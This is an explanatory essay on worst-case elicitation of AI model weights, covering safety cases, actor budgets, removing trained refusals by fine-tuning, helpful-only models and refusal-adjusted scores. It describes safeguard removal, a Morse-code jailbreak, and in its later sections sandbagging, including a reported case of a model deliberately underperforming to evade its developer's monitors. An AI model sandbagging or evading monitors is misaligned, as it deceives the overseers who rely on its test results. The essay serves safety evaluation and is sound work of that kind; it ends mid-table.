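# Worst-case elicitation: the evidence needed for capability claims about AI model weights

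## What a claim about model weights covers

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that its training produces. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware. Deploying a model means putting its weights to use in some setting. A company may deploy a model through a chat website, with user accounts, a filter on requests and staff who can shut accounts down. It may also publish the weights for anyone to download. This is called open release, and it lets each recipient choose the setting.

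Developers make safety claims about products and about weights, and the two need different evidence. A deployment-specific claim, such as "This product will not help a novice build a weapon", covers one product or setting, with its safeguards and access rules. A weights-level claim, such as "Nothing made from these weights will help a novice build a weapon", is about what a model can do and has to hold in every deployment of its weights. Filters, account checks and refusals trained into the model can support only the deployment-specific claim.

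Model weights can leave the developer's control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's first policy on catastrophic risks, separated deployment risks, which come from active use of a model, from containment risks, which come from "merely possessing" one. Its example of a containment risk was a malicious actor who steals a model and uses it to produce weapons of mass destruction. The thief would not get the filter, which runs on the developer's server. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but they are easy to remove. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, note that fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small set of examples) is often enough to remove a model's safeguards. The new owner can also add a scaffold, a program around the model that gives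 it tools, memory and repeated steps. This can turn a model that answers questions into one that runs code, reads the error message and tries again. Training on new data can also give the weights an ability they lacked at release.

Taken literally, the claim that a model's weights lack a capability is false of almost any model, because a group with unlimited money could start from the files and train its way to any system that anyone knows how to build. A usable claim about weights therefore has to specify an actor and an elicitation budget, meaning the money, computing power, data, skill and time that actor is assumed to have. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability on a task, by prompting, training, tools or more computing time. Worst-case elicitation is at least as strong as that of the most capable actor the claim covers. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a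 rough limit of this kind. It counted a model as dangerous if the model already had the relevant ability, or if post-training techniques costing less than 1% of the total training cost would bring it out.

### Capability and propensity

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines a capability, roughly, as a task that a model can complete, and a propensity as a behaviour that it may show along the way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behaviour". Refusing is a propensity. A model that refuses to write a program for breaking into a server may be able to write one, so a tester can't tell from the refusal whether the model has that capability.

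Good behaviour is also a poor guide to ability across models. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10, close to none, between models' scores for safe behaviour and their general ability as rated by users of a public ranking site. This is only indirect evidence, because the ratings cover general language ability and no specifically dangerous skill, but it gives no support for inferring either property from the other.

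Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split risk in a way that shows where each property enters. Their subject is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In simplified form:

P(harm) = P(can) × P(will, given that it can) × P(harm, given that it will)

The product is small if any one factor is small. If we apply the formula to misuse by a hostile actor who has the weights, the middle factor rises to nearly 1, because the actor decides what the model attempts and can train the refusals away. The developer's monitoring can't lower the last factor either, so the developer can only argue that P(can) is small.

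Writers on the subject sometimes confuse claims about a model's weights with claims about a product. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a sample argument that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports it partly by noting that safety training makes the system refuse in the scenarios tested. Those refusals are decent evidence about a product, but they cannot support a claim that covers every modification, since one obvious modification is to remove them.

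### The inability argument

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Every safety case has to state its scope. For AI, that includes whether the developer will release the weights or only let customers send requests, through an API, to a model on the company's machines.

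An inability argument says that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) phrases it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A control argument says instead that the system is not capable of X "given existing safeguards", and a trustworthiness argument grants the ability but holds that the system will behave well anyway. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a diamond that is safe from a robber if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness). If the jail is opened, the control argument fails, but the infant still cannot reach the diamond. Inability may not last either, because an open model can be trained further, just as an infant grows up.

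Clymer and colleagues also set out the steps of an inability argument. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, works out how someone could cause the harm if the model had no restrictions. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safer or easier than the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails them could not carry out the attack either. The model must fail them even after being fine-tuned specifically for them. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities, that the model will not acquire them later during deployment, and that the red team was about as good at finding routes to harm as the attackers it stands in for. The argument needs all of these premises, and those about the testers are harder to establish than those about the model.

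Failing the tasks has to mean scoring below a set level. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it.

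In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model, M, on 100 held-out cyber tasks, which were absent from the training data, so M cannot have memorised the answers. The developer sets the threshold at 60% solved. As released, M solves 12%. It solves 18% without its refusals, 24% after fine-tuning, and 31% with the best scaffold the testers can build. The weights-level claim is that nobody working within the stated budget can get M to 60%.

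### Why a score is a lower bound

Each of M's four scores is a lower bound. If someone borrows a van and reaches 90 km/h on the way to work, that single drive establishes that the van's top speed is at least 90. A promise that the van will never reach 130 needs an upper bound. The drive is very weak evidence for one, and another year of driving to work would not settle the question. There was traffic, the driver was cautious, and a good mechanic could tune the engine and disconnect the speed limiter, if the van has one.

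Tests of AI models are lopsided in the same way. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can prove a capability exists by demonstrating it, while a failure may only mean that the model did not reveal what it can do. Shah and colleagues call it naive to infer that outsiders cannot cause harm with a model because the developer's own testers could not, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a provider's capability evaluation "a lower bound, not an upper bound" and asks providers to publish it as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, a claim that leaves out those conditions "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

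*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release, and testers could not have found it from refusals in plain English, however many they collected. The paper concludes more generally that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

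Scores can also overstate a model's capabilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warns that its own elicitation guidelines may produce an overestimate if evaluators treat some real failures as spurious. It also warns of underestimates, because easily fixed limitations may never show up as distinct, correctable failures. So a score may not be a lower bound on capability unless evaluators run the test carefully.

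The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the best score reachable within the elicitation budget. For M as released, the gap is at least 19 points, because the testers raised the score from 12% to 31% with the same starting weights. The gap for the 31% score is unknown. That score is 29 points below the threshold, which is reassuring only if there is reason to think the gap is smaller than 29 points. The reason has to come from evidence other than the score, such as how much additional elicitation tends to raise scores.

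### Where the standard came from

The demand for strong elicitation grew out of company policies. In September 2023, ARC Evals, the evaluation group that is now METR, published a post on what it called responsible scaling policies. *Scaling AI Safely*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that the group had helped Anthropic write its policy, which had come out a few days earlier. In December, OpenAI published the similarly structured *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, whose aims included "testing for any possible worst-case scenarios". These policies tied companies' duties to test results, so an evaluator who underestimated a model's capabilities could now leave out safeguards that the policy would otherwise have required. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed this by defining post-training techniques as the best elicitation methods the company knew of at the time, including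 fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering.

The safety-case papers of 2024 made this reasoning explicit. In March, Clymer and colleagues required an inability argument to hold even if the developer open-sourced the system and removed every restriction. In November, Goemans and colleagues included in their template a claim that the model was not under-elicited. They required separate evidence for this claim and asked for more thorough elicitation when the attacker in question is more sophisticated.

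Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July of that year, devotes its main sections to a safety roadmap and risk reports, so the 2023 and 2025 wordings are now of historical interest. Outside reviews still use the standard, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they justify the claim that their elicitation matches the efforts of potential threat actors. One framework scored 50% on this criterion because it listed sensible methods but never connected them to what such actors might do.

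### When a developer needs which claim

The need for a claim about the weights is clearest when a model is released openly. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively take an open system offline, because people can copy and share it, so its safety case may need more foresight. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concludes that elicitation testing must come before release wherever there will be no control afterwards.

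Weak security has the same effect, but later. If a capable thief could take the weights, a claim that relies on filters and account checks holds only until they are stolen. This is why Clymer and colleagues make secured weights a premise of every control argument.

A developer also needs a weights-level claim, or something close to it, when it justifies going without safeguards by arguing that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Shah and colleagues say that developers typically use dangerous-capability tests to make this argument. The requirement is somewhat weaker for a model behind an API, because the developer can still withdraw the model. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample inability argument for such a model. It allows for a year of expected progress in scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training with more than 10% of the computing power of the original training run, and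 it no longer holds once developments exceed those allowances. An argument for published weights can also stop holding, but the developer cannot then withdraw the copies other people have downloaded.

A deployment-specific claim is enough when the developer keeps the weights secure, decides who gets access and in what form, monitors use and can switch the model off. The evidence then concerns the safeguards, above all how hard a red team has to work to get past them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes separate Capabilities Reports, on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Safeguards Reports, on whether the protections are effective. Once a model has crossed its threshold, the weights-level claim is false and the developer can make only the deployment-specific one. Buhl and colleagues expected this to become normal as systems improve. For much the same reason,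 Clymer and colleagues rated capability tests as strong evidence that scales poorly to more powerful systems.

M's 12% is relevant evidence if the model stays behind a filtered API, although customers can still build their own scaffolds and look for ways around the refusals. If the developer publishes the weights, the 12% is no longer relevant, and the argument has to start from 31%.

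## Fixing the actor, the budget and the period

Unlimited training could turn M's weights into almost any system. More directly, somebody could overwrite them with the weights of a much stronger model that has the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and number of weights). The result would solve every task that the stronger model solves. If "any deployment" includes changes like these, the claim is no longer about M, because it would be equally true or false of every model with that architecture. Scaffolds cause a similar problem, because a program built around M could send each task to a stronger model and return its answer.

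Few testers would go that far. But as Shah and colleagues point out, there is always some further way to improve a model's score on a task. The developer therefore has to choose when to stop elicitation and state that stopping point in the claim.

### The claim as a formula

A weights-level claim can be written as a claim about a maximum, namely the highest score that a stated actor could reach with the weights, on a stated budget, up to a stated date:

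C(W, a, B, T) = max S(e(W)), over all e in E(a, B, T)

Here W is the weights, a is the actor, such as a lone programmer, a criminal group or a state agency, B is the actor's elicitation budget, and T is the date the claim expires. E(a, B, T) is the set of elicitation methods the actor could carry out within the budget by that date, including any that other people publish before then. Each e is one such method, such as a particular training run followed by a particular scaffold, and e(W) is the system produced by applying it to the weights. S is that system's average score on the chosen tasks, so one lucky run does not count. C is then what this actor can get the weights to do, and the developer claims that C is below the threshold.

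The set E has to exclude methods whose results come from something other than W, such as overwriting the weights or calling a stronger model. The distinction is not always clear, but testers can check a doubtful case by running the same method on a model that the actor could already get elsewhere. If that model scores just as high, W has added nothing. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

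C is the maximum score over all methods in E, so no score that testers obtain with one of those methods can exceed it. M's 31% is therefore a lower bound on C, and M's elicitation gap is C minus 31 points. A bigger budget or a later date adds methods to E and removes none, since the actor can leave money unspent, so C can rise with B and T but never fall. A claim that holds for $10 million also holds for any smaller budget, but it may fail for a larger one.

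The number of attempts belongs in the budget as well. Testers often report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts at a task has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. Zhang asks which of the two numbers better reflects the time and money an actor can sustain. The answer depends on the attack. Someone working on a private copy of the target's software can keep retrying for hours, whereas someone probing a live bank may get only a few tries before the bank notices.

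For M, the developer's first draft of the claim might read: "M is incapable of serious cyberattacks, however anyone deploys it." Two reviewers could argue about that sentence indefinitely, because it specifies neither the attack nor the attacker, nor what the attacker may do to M. A testable version, with hypothetical figures, would be:

> Before 31 December 2027, no team of up to ten professional security and machine-learning engineers can use public data, $1 million of computing and six months of work to build a system on M's weights that solves at least 60 of the 100 held-out tasks.

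Anyone who doubts this claim can test it by hiring ten such engineers. If they build a system that reliably solves 60 tasks, the claim is false. Failure would support the claim but not prove it, since no team can try every method in E. The wording also makes clear that the claim does not cover a state agency with its own private records of software flaws, or a team that starts work in 2028.

### How published standards describe the effort

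In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR asks for a score that represents what a model could probably do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model without repeating its original training. In its 2025 strategy paper (Shah et al.), Google DeepMind defines elicitation in almost the same words, but asks for an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out".

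DeepMind's version is better in one respect, because it gives testers somebody to compare themselves with. But "motivated" leaves out the actor's means, and a teenager can be as motivated as an intelligence service. "Comparable" is also too weak for an upper bound, since testers who put in about as much effort as an attacker will sometimes do worse. Shah and colleagues consider requiring testers to put in more effort than the attacker, weighted by quality, but judge this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave open how much effort is appropriate.

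METR's wording includes no actor, but its guidelines add a check. Evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team should later try to prove them wrong. This turns a judgement about what is plausible into a prediction that could turn out to be false. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them for a full evaluation. Neither organisation's wording includes a sum of money or a date, so neither could replace B and T in M's claim.

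European rules have a similar gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks developers to consider other software and computing power used with the model "as reasonably foreseeable". According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the code requires elicitation to match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Developers still have to work out who those misusers are.

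Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in twelve developers' safety frameworks as of April 2026. The most specific came from Magic, an AI company, which described a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Several others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what threat actors would do, but this aim does not define the range. Microsoft's framework ties elicitation to the resources of the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave that wording a score of 75% and recommended that Microsoft state what those resources are and how much computing power its testers use for fine-tuning.

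The choice of actor can decide whether the evidence supports a claim. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The same evidence might have supported a claim limited to lone amateurs. Zhang therefore wants developers to describe the actor before they run the tests, as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The proposal is untested, but the case for fixing the actor first is strong, because a developer who has already seen the scores can pick an actor weak enough for the model to pass.

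The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has already sorted potential thieves of model weights into five tiers, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable state-level institutions. Zhang summarises the second tier as one person with a good knowledge of information security, a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. But the people who can steal a model may not be the ones who gain most from it. Google DeepMind argues in its framework that the people a model would help most with chemical or biological weapons probably lack a crime syndicate's ability to steal it. A claim about a closed model can therefore concentrate on capable thieves and anyone they might supply. Nobody needs to steal an openly released model, so OpenAI had to consider a much wider range of attackers before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

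### What a red team stands in for

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying a model or interacting with it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do in deployment, where inputs may unlock behaviour the tests never triggered. For instance, a model might sandbag, which means performing badly on purpose in a test and at full strength later.

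The same fine-tuning run can be used to bound both what a human adversary could do with the model and what the model could do itself, but the developer has to argue for each bound separately. For the first, it needs to know how much skill and labour the adversary could apply. For the second, it needs to show either that sandbagging is unlikely or that training would have removed it. A claim about weights held by an attacker needs both arguments, because a model that hides an ability from testers might still show it to the attacker.

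In each case, the developer replaces something it cannot test with a testable substitute, which Clymer calls a bounding adversary. The substitute must be at least as dangerous as what it replaces. The substitute for the model is a version built to behave as badly as the real one plausibly could, and the substitute for human attackers is a red team. If the red team is at least as good as the attackers in every relevant respect and has at least their budget, the attackers should not beat its best score. That score, otherwise only a lower bound, then serves as an upper bound for those attackers.

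In the Redwood Research post, Clymer uses a red team of 100 full-time contractors to stand in for lone-wolf terrorists, arguing that the team has more people than all the likely lone attackers together and that each member is probably more skilled. This is plausible, though the post offers no data on either group. Actors can also differ in the data they have. Goemans and colleagues note that a nation state may have a private database of software vulnerabilities. Better examples can make fine-tuning more effective, so a red team without such data could get a weaker result than a state, however many people it hired. M's claim avoids this problem by limiting the actor to public data.

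The comparison also assumes that the deployment is stationary, meaning that the model and its surroundings stay fixed, but the surroundings of published weights change. A red team works for some months and then disbands, while thousands of researchers go on trying ideas for years and publish the ones that work. A lone attacker gets those methods free, and they enter E in the formula as soon as the attacker can use them, even if the attacker's budget has not changed. Clymer concludes that a developer probably cannot build a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". He argues for periodic testing because, while the weights remain secure, a red team can read the same new papers as the attackers and repeat its tests. If the weights are not secure, the developer has to forecast how far methods will improve before T, which gets harder as T moves further away.

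### Eliciting an ability and teaching a new one

M's score rose from 18% to 24% after fine-tuning. The training may have brought out skills that M already had, or it may have taught M new ones. The formula counts new skills too, provided that teaching them fits the budget. A developer might object that the attacker supplied these skills, but I think any useful claim has to count them, because a hospital that loses its records is harmed just as much if the attacker first had to teach M how to break in.

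Whether an ability is latent or absent still affects how much data and computing power an actor needs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that bringing out a latent ability can take very little of either, so an actor with few resources may be able to do it. Teaching an absent ability takes more, and the amount is easier to predict.

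Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and as creation if it adds new behaviours to the set. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives a tiny probability to a vast number of texts, including many programs that it will never write in practice.

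A large gain can still be elicitation. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for good answers and pays a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from its original behaviour. For two possible answers, the best solution to this trade-off satisfies

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + (difference in reward) / β

If the right answer starts out 1,000 times rarer than the usual wrong one, it becomes the more likely of the two once its extra reward exceeds about 6.9β (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). A tester who made one attempt before training and one after would probably see a failure turn into a success, even though the model could already produce the answer before training. Li and Liu accept that their line depends on the base model, the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the computing budget, and that no unique procedure estimates it. Because the line can't be drawn without a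 budget, it can't replace the budget in a claim.

Excess description length, or EDL, is an attempt to measure the difference in bits. A model assigns a probability to the correct answer for each training example, and the less likely it considers that answer, the more bits it takes to encode. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and 1/8 costs three. The tester records this cost for each example just before the model trains on it. After training, the tester measures the average cost on fresh examples. With n training examples,

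EDL = (sum of the n recorded costs) − n × (final average cost on fresh examples)

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, starting at 3 bits per example and finishing at 0.5. The first stays at 3 bits for ten examples, then drops to 0.5 and stays there, so its EDL is 10 × (3 − 0.5), or 25 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set and averages 1.75 bits per example, so its EDL is 1,000 × (1.75 − 0.5), or 1,250 bits. The two models would perform identically on tests given before and after training. The difference in EDL suggests that the first needed very little information from the data, while the second had to learn much more from it.

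Donoway and colleagues prove several properties of the measure:

- Its expected value is never negative, provided that no training step makes the model worse on average.
- If the answers in the training data are random, so that there is nothing to learn, its expected value is zero.
- Divided by n, its expected value equals the amount by which the final model improves on the average model along the way, measured by expected cost.
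- With unlimited data and a training method that finds the best available model, the difference per example between EDL and an older measure, surplus description length, shrinks to zero. The older measure uses the best possible final cost in place of the cost actually achieved.

These results show that EDL is a sensible measure of what a model has learned from a dataset, but none of them shows where the boundary between elicitation and teaching lies.

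The evidence on that point comes from simplified models and experiments. EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows in elicitation, but may rise at first in teaching, because a model can't perform a skill with many separate parts until training has covered most of them. *Bits That Count* (2026), a companion paper, found in experiments that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases only a few bits from a single example. In the most convincing test, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in another notation. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then began to show the elicitation pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

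The nearest thing to a cut-off is a number of bits per trained parameter. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small set of parameters, and they do worse than full fine-tuning once those parameters have too much to store. Donoway and colleagues report that this happens at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and at 1 bit or more in teaching. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), also suggests that elicitation requires little storage. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

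A developer could not yet use such a number in a safety claim. Donoway and colleagues describe the thresholds as empirical observations and say their precise values are still an open question, and the models they list have at most 14 billion parameters. EDL also changes with the training algorithm, and the analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples with correct answers. Testers can calculate EDL only after a training run, so they can use it to classify a gain they have already achieved but not to find an ability that none of their datasets brought out.

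It could still help to interpret M's 24%. If EDL per example was still rising when the testers ran out of data, the score may reflect the size of their dataset more than any limit of M, and an actor with a larger dataset might well reach a higher one.

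## Removing refusals before testing

Testers raised M's score from 12% to 18% by removing its refusals, before anyone trained it on cyber tasks. A grading program that checks only for a solution gives zero whether a model fails a task or refuses it, so both failures and refusals lowered M's original score. Suppose that M, as released, refused 25 of the 100 tasks and solved 12 of the other 75. Without its refusals, it attempts all 100 and solves six of the 25 it had refused, which brings the total to 18. It fails the other 19, but testers can now read those attempts to see what went wrong.

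### Making a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model is a version trained to comply with requests that the released version refuses. The developer can switch off any separate filter. To avoid refusals trained into the weights, the developer can keep a copy of the model that never had safety training or train the finished model to comply.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that a developer may have no copy of a model from before refusal training, because it may train the model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. The developer then has to make a helpful-only version for the tests, as OpenAI did when it trained the refusals out of its gpt-oss models. Anyone who steals this version gets a model that refuses nothing, so Bowen and colleagues recommend restricting access to it.

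### Two checks on the result

Bowen and colleagues require such a model to refuse no requests and to do at least as well as the released version on uncontroversial subjects. If it still refuses, or if the extra training has damaged it, its score will be too low.

They ran both checks on five of Meta's openly released Llama models after training each on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers. They measured refusals on 39 dangerous chemistry requests, knowledge on multiple-choice chemistry questions, and general ability on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Each cell gives the results before and after training, and B stands for billions of parameters.

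| Llama model | Refusals | Chemistry questions | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1B | 74% → 8% | 22% → 23% | 60% → 58% |
| 3.2, 3B | 84% → 3% | 28% → 29% | 73% → 72% |
| 3.1, 8B | 80% → 8% | 54% → 52% | 80% → 80% |
| 3.1, 70B | 46% → 8% | 64% → 64% | 86% → 86% |
| 3.3, 70B | 64% → 21% | 66% → 66% | 86% → 86% |

The training barely lowered the models' scores on the two ability tests. But the chemistry result means little for the two smallest models. They started at about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so they showed no knowledge that the training could have removed.

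The last row shows why testers should measure refusals in the domain they are testing. The retrained Llama 3.3 refused only 5% of AdvBench, a general collection of harmful requests, which looks close to a pass. But it still refused about eight of the 39 chemistry requests. Meta had a similar problem in its cyber tests, where models it described as running "without guardrails" still refused requests.

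General benchmarks can also miss side effects. A reader's comment on *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* describes an experiment that removed refusals by editing the weights directly. The edited model was more likely to repeat popular falsehoods, although its internal activity suggested that it still encoded the right answers. A standard comparison of its outputs before and after the edit did not reveal the change. This is one informal report, but it is a reason to include some tasks close to the dangerous ones in the ability check.

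### When prompting is enough

Once a developer has a helpful-only model, it can prompt the same model for every test, in biology, cyber or anything else. Training a separate version for each dangerous task costs much more. The Redwood Research post sets out the argument a developer would need in order to stop at prompting. It has three premises:

1. **The developer has listed the ways the model might underperform.** The post gives three examples. The model might sandbag. It might have a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, even after training to be purely helpful. Or it might imitate people: told to fool a detector that reads its internal activity, it might write what a person would say to such an instruction and never work out how to do it.
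2. **Helpful-only training removes most of them.** Training can correct a behaviour that appears during training. If the developer includes some dangerous tasks, an aversion to harm will probably show up there and disappear.
3. **Whatever is left is unlikely.** A model might sandbag only on the few tests that matter most, so that the behaviour never appears in training. The developer then needs separate evidence that the model is not doing this.

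Nobody can prove that the list in the first premise is complete, and the post describes its own list as partial. The second premise also has a gap. A model that imitates people would do so throughout helpful-only training, but if people wrote the example answers, the training would reward the imitation rather than remove it.

The premise that the leftovers are unlikely is the weakest, because helpful-only training provides no evidence about behaviour that never appears during that training. The premise therefore needs other evidence, some of which is out of date. In the post, Clymer judged that the models of the time could barely reason their way to sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes tests in which Astra deliberately underperformed, under pressure to evade OpenAI's monitors, and was not detected.

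Even if all three premises hold, they establish only what the model can do when asked. An attacker who has the weights can also train the model. M's claim covers six months of work by ten engineers, so its testers can't treat 18% as the final result.

### Testing without a helpful-only model

Outside testers usually get only the released version of a closed model. They can instead ask it harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge as the dangerous task. Bowen and colleagues used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are close enough to weapons work to be informative but mild enough that released models almost never refuse them. The score is a lower bound on what the model knows, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could plan a synthesis or correct one that had gone wrong.

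Another substitute is to adjust the score for refusals. OpenAI does this in some of its biology tests by counting every refusal as a correct answer. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63%, which is below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Counting its 16 refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raised the score to 90%. A reader who saw only the raw score would have wrongly concluded that Astra was below the warning level.

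SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, adjusted some of its Astra scores differently, by leaving refused questions out of the calculation. If s is the share of questions solved and r the share refused, the two adjusted scores are

refusals counted as solved: s + r

refusals left out: s / (1 − r)

For the 60 laboratory questions, leaving refusals out would give 38/44, or 86%. For M as released, counting refusals as solved gives 37%, and leaving them out gives 16%. Leaving them out assumes that the model would do equally well on the questions it refused, which was slightly wrong for M, whose true figure was 18%. Counting them as solved is safer. M's 37% is still well under the 60% threshold, so its developer could have learned from the original test alone that M would fall below the threshold even without refusals.

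OpenAI calls its adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on the effect of refusals. Better prompts or tools might also have fixed some of Astra's six wrong answers.

Outsiders can also try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. A failed jailbreak shows only that the model still refused, which becomes weaker evidence about its capabilities as developers train models to resist such prompts.

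None of these methods is as good as access to a helpful-only version. Outsiders can make their own if the weights are open, as Bowen and colleagues did, but otherwise they depend on the developer to provide one. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra and SecureBio tested how well it could reproduce published biological AI models. Its reproductions reached 83% of the reported performance on average, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

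### What companies reported in 2025

Bowen and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, compared what leading developers had published about tests before and after safety measures. They found that companies rarely reported both:

- OpenAI did so for its o1 model, with scores and a description of its methods.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 and reported whether it had crossed set thresholds. It did not specify how often that version refused, and it gave no results for the released one.
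- Google reported only on the released version of Gemini 1.5. It wrote that refusals had become more frequent, without giving a rate. Meanwhile, its customers could fine-tune the model on any data they liked, which made the refusals easy to remove.
- Meta wrote one sentence about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, and readers could not tell which version it had tested.
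- Alibaba published a brief check of whether Qwen complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation at all for its V3 model.

Outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, had mostly tested released versions. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute recorded tests of helpful-only models at two companies and found no mention of such tests at two others.

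To show why both kinds of result matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four released models. They measured knowledge with the WMDP-Chem questions. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests like those a would-be poisoner might type, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry knowledge | Complied with dangerous requests |
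|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount of chemistry, but GPT-4o complied at least three times as often. Because a thief could remove the refusals from stolen weights, o1 would be as worrying as GPT-4o if it were stolen. Someone who looked only at refusals would miss this and group o1 with Gemini.

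The study's numbers can't support decisions about real models. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% is four to six answers, and another language model graded the answers. Bowen and colleagues call their cut-offs of 60% knowledge and 20% compliance arbitrary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their summary of the study. With a knowledge cut-off of 80%, all four models would pass.

The paper also suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro "may be safe even as open-weight models". Its evidence is a multiple-choice test of the released versions, which is much weaker than worst-case elicitation and doesn't support that conclusion.

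Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that a safety case needs only one good argument, so a developer that has shown its model lacks a dangerous capability can skip testing its safeguards. They reply that those tests show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. This is a good reason to test both capabilities and safeguards.

### Practice in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported tests of helpful-only versions in 2026, most of them in biology. In the Astra card, OpenAI used one for its "Critical" biological threshold, which concerns help for experts who want to create new threats, because it had trained Astra to refuse much of that work. Three of the tests allow a direct comparison:

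| Test | Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

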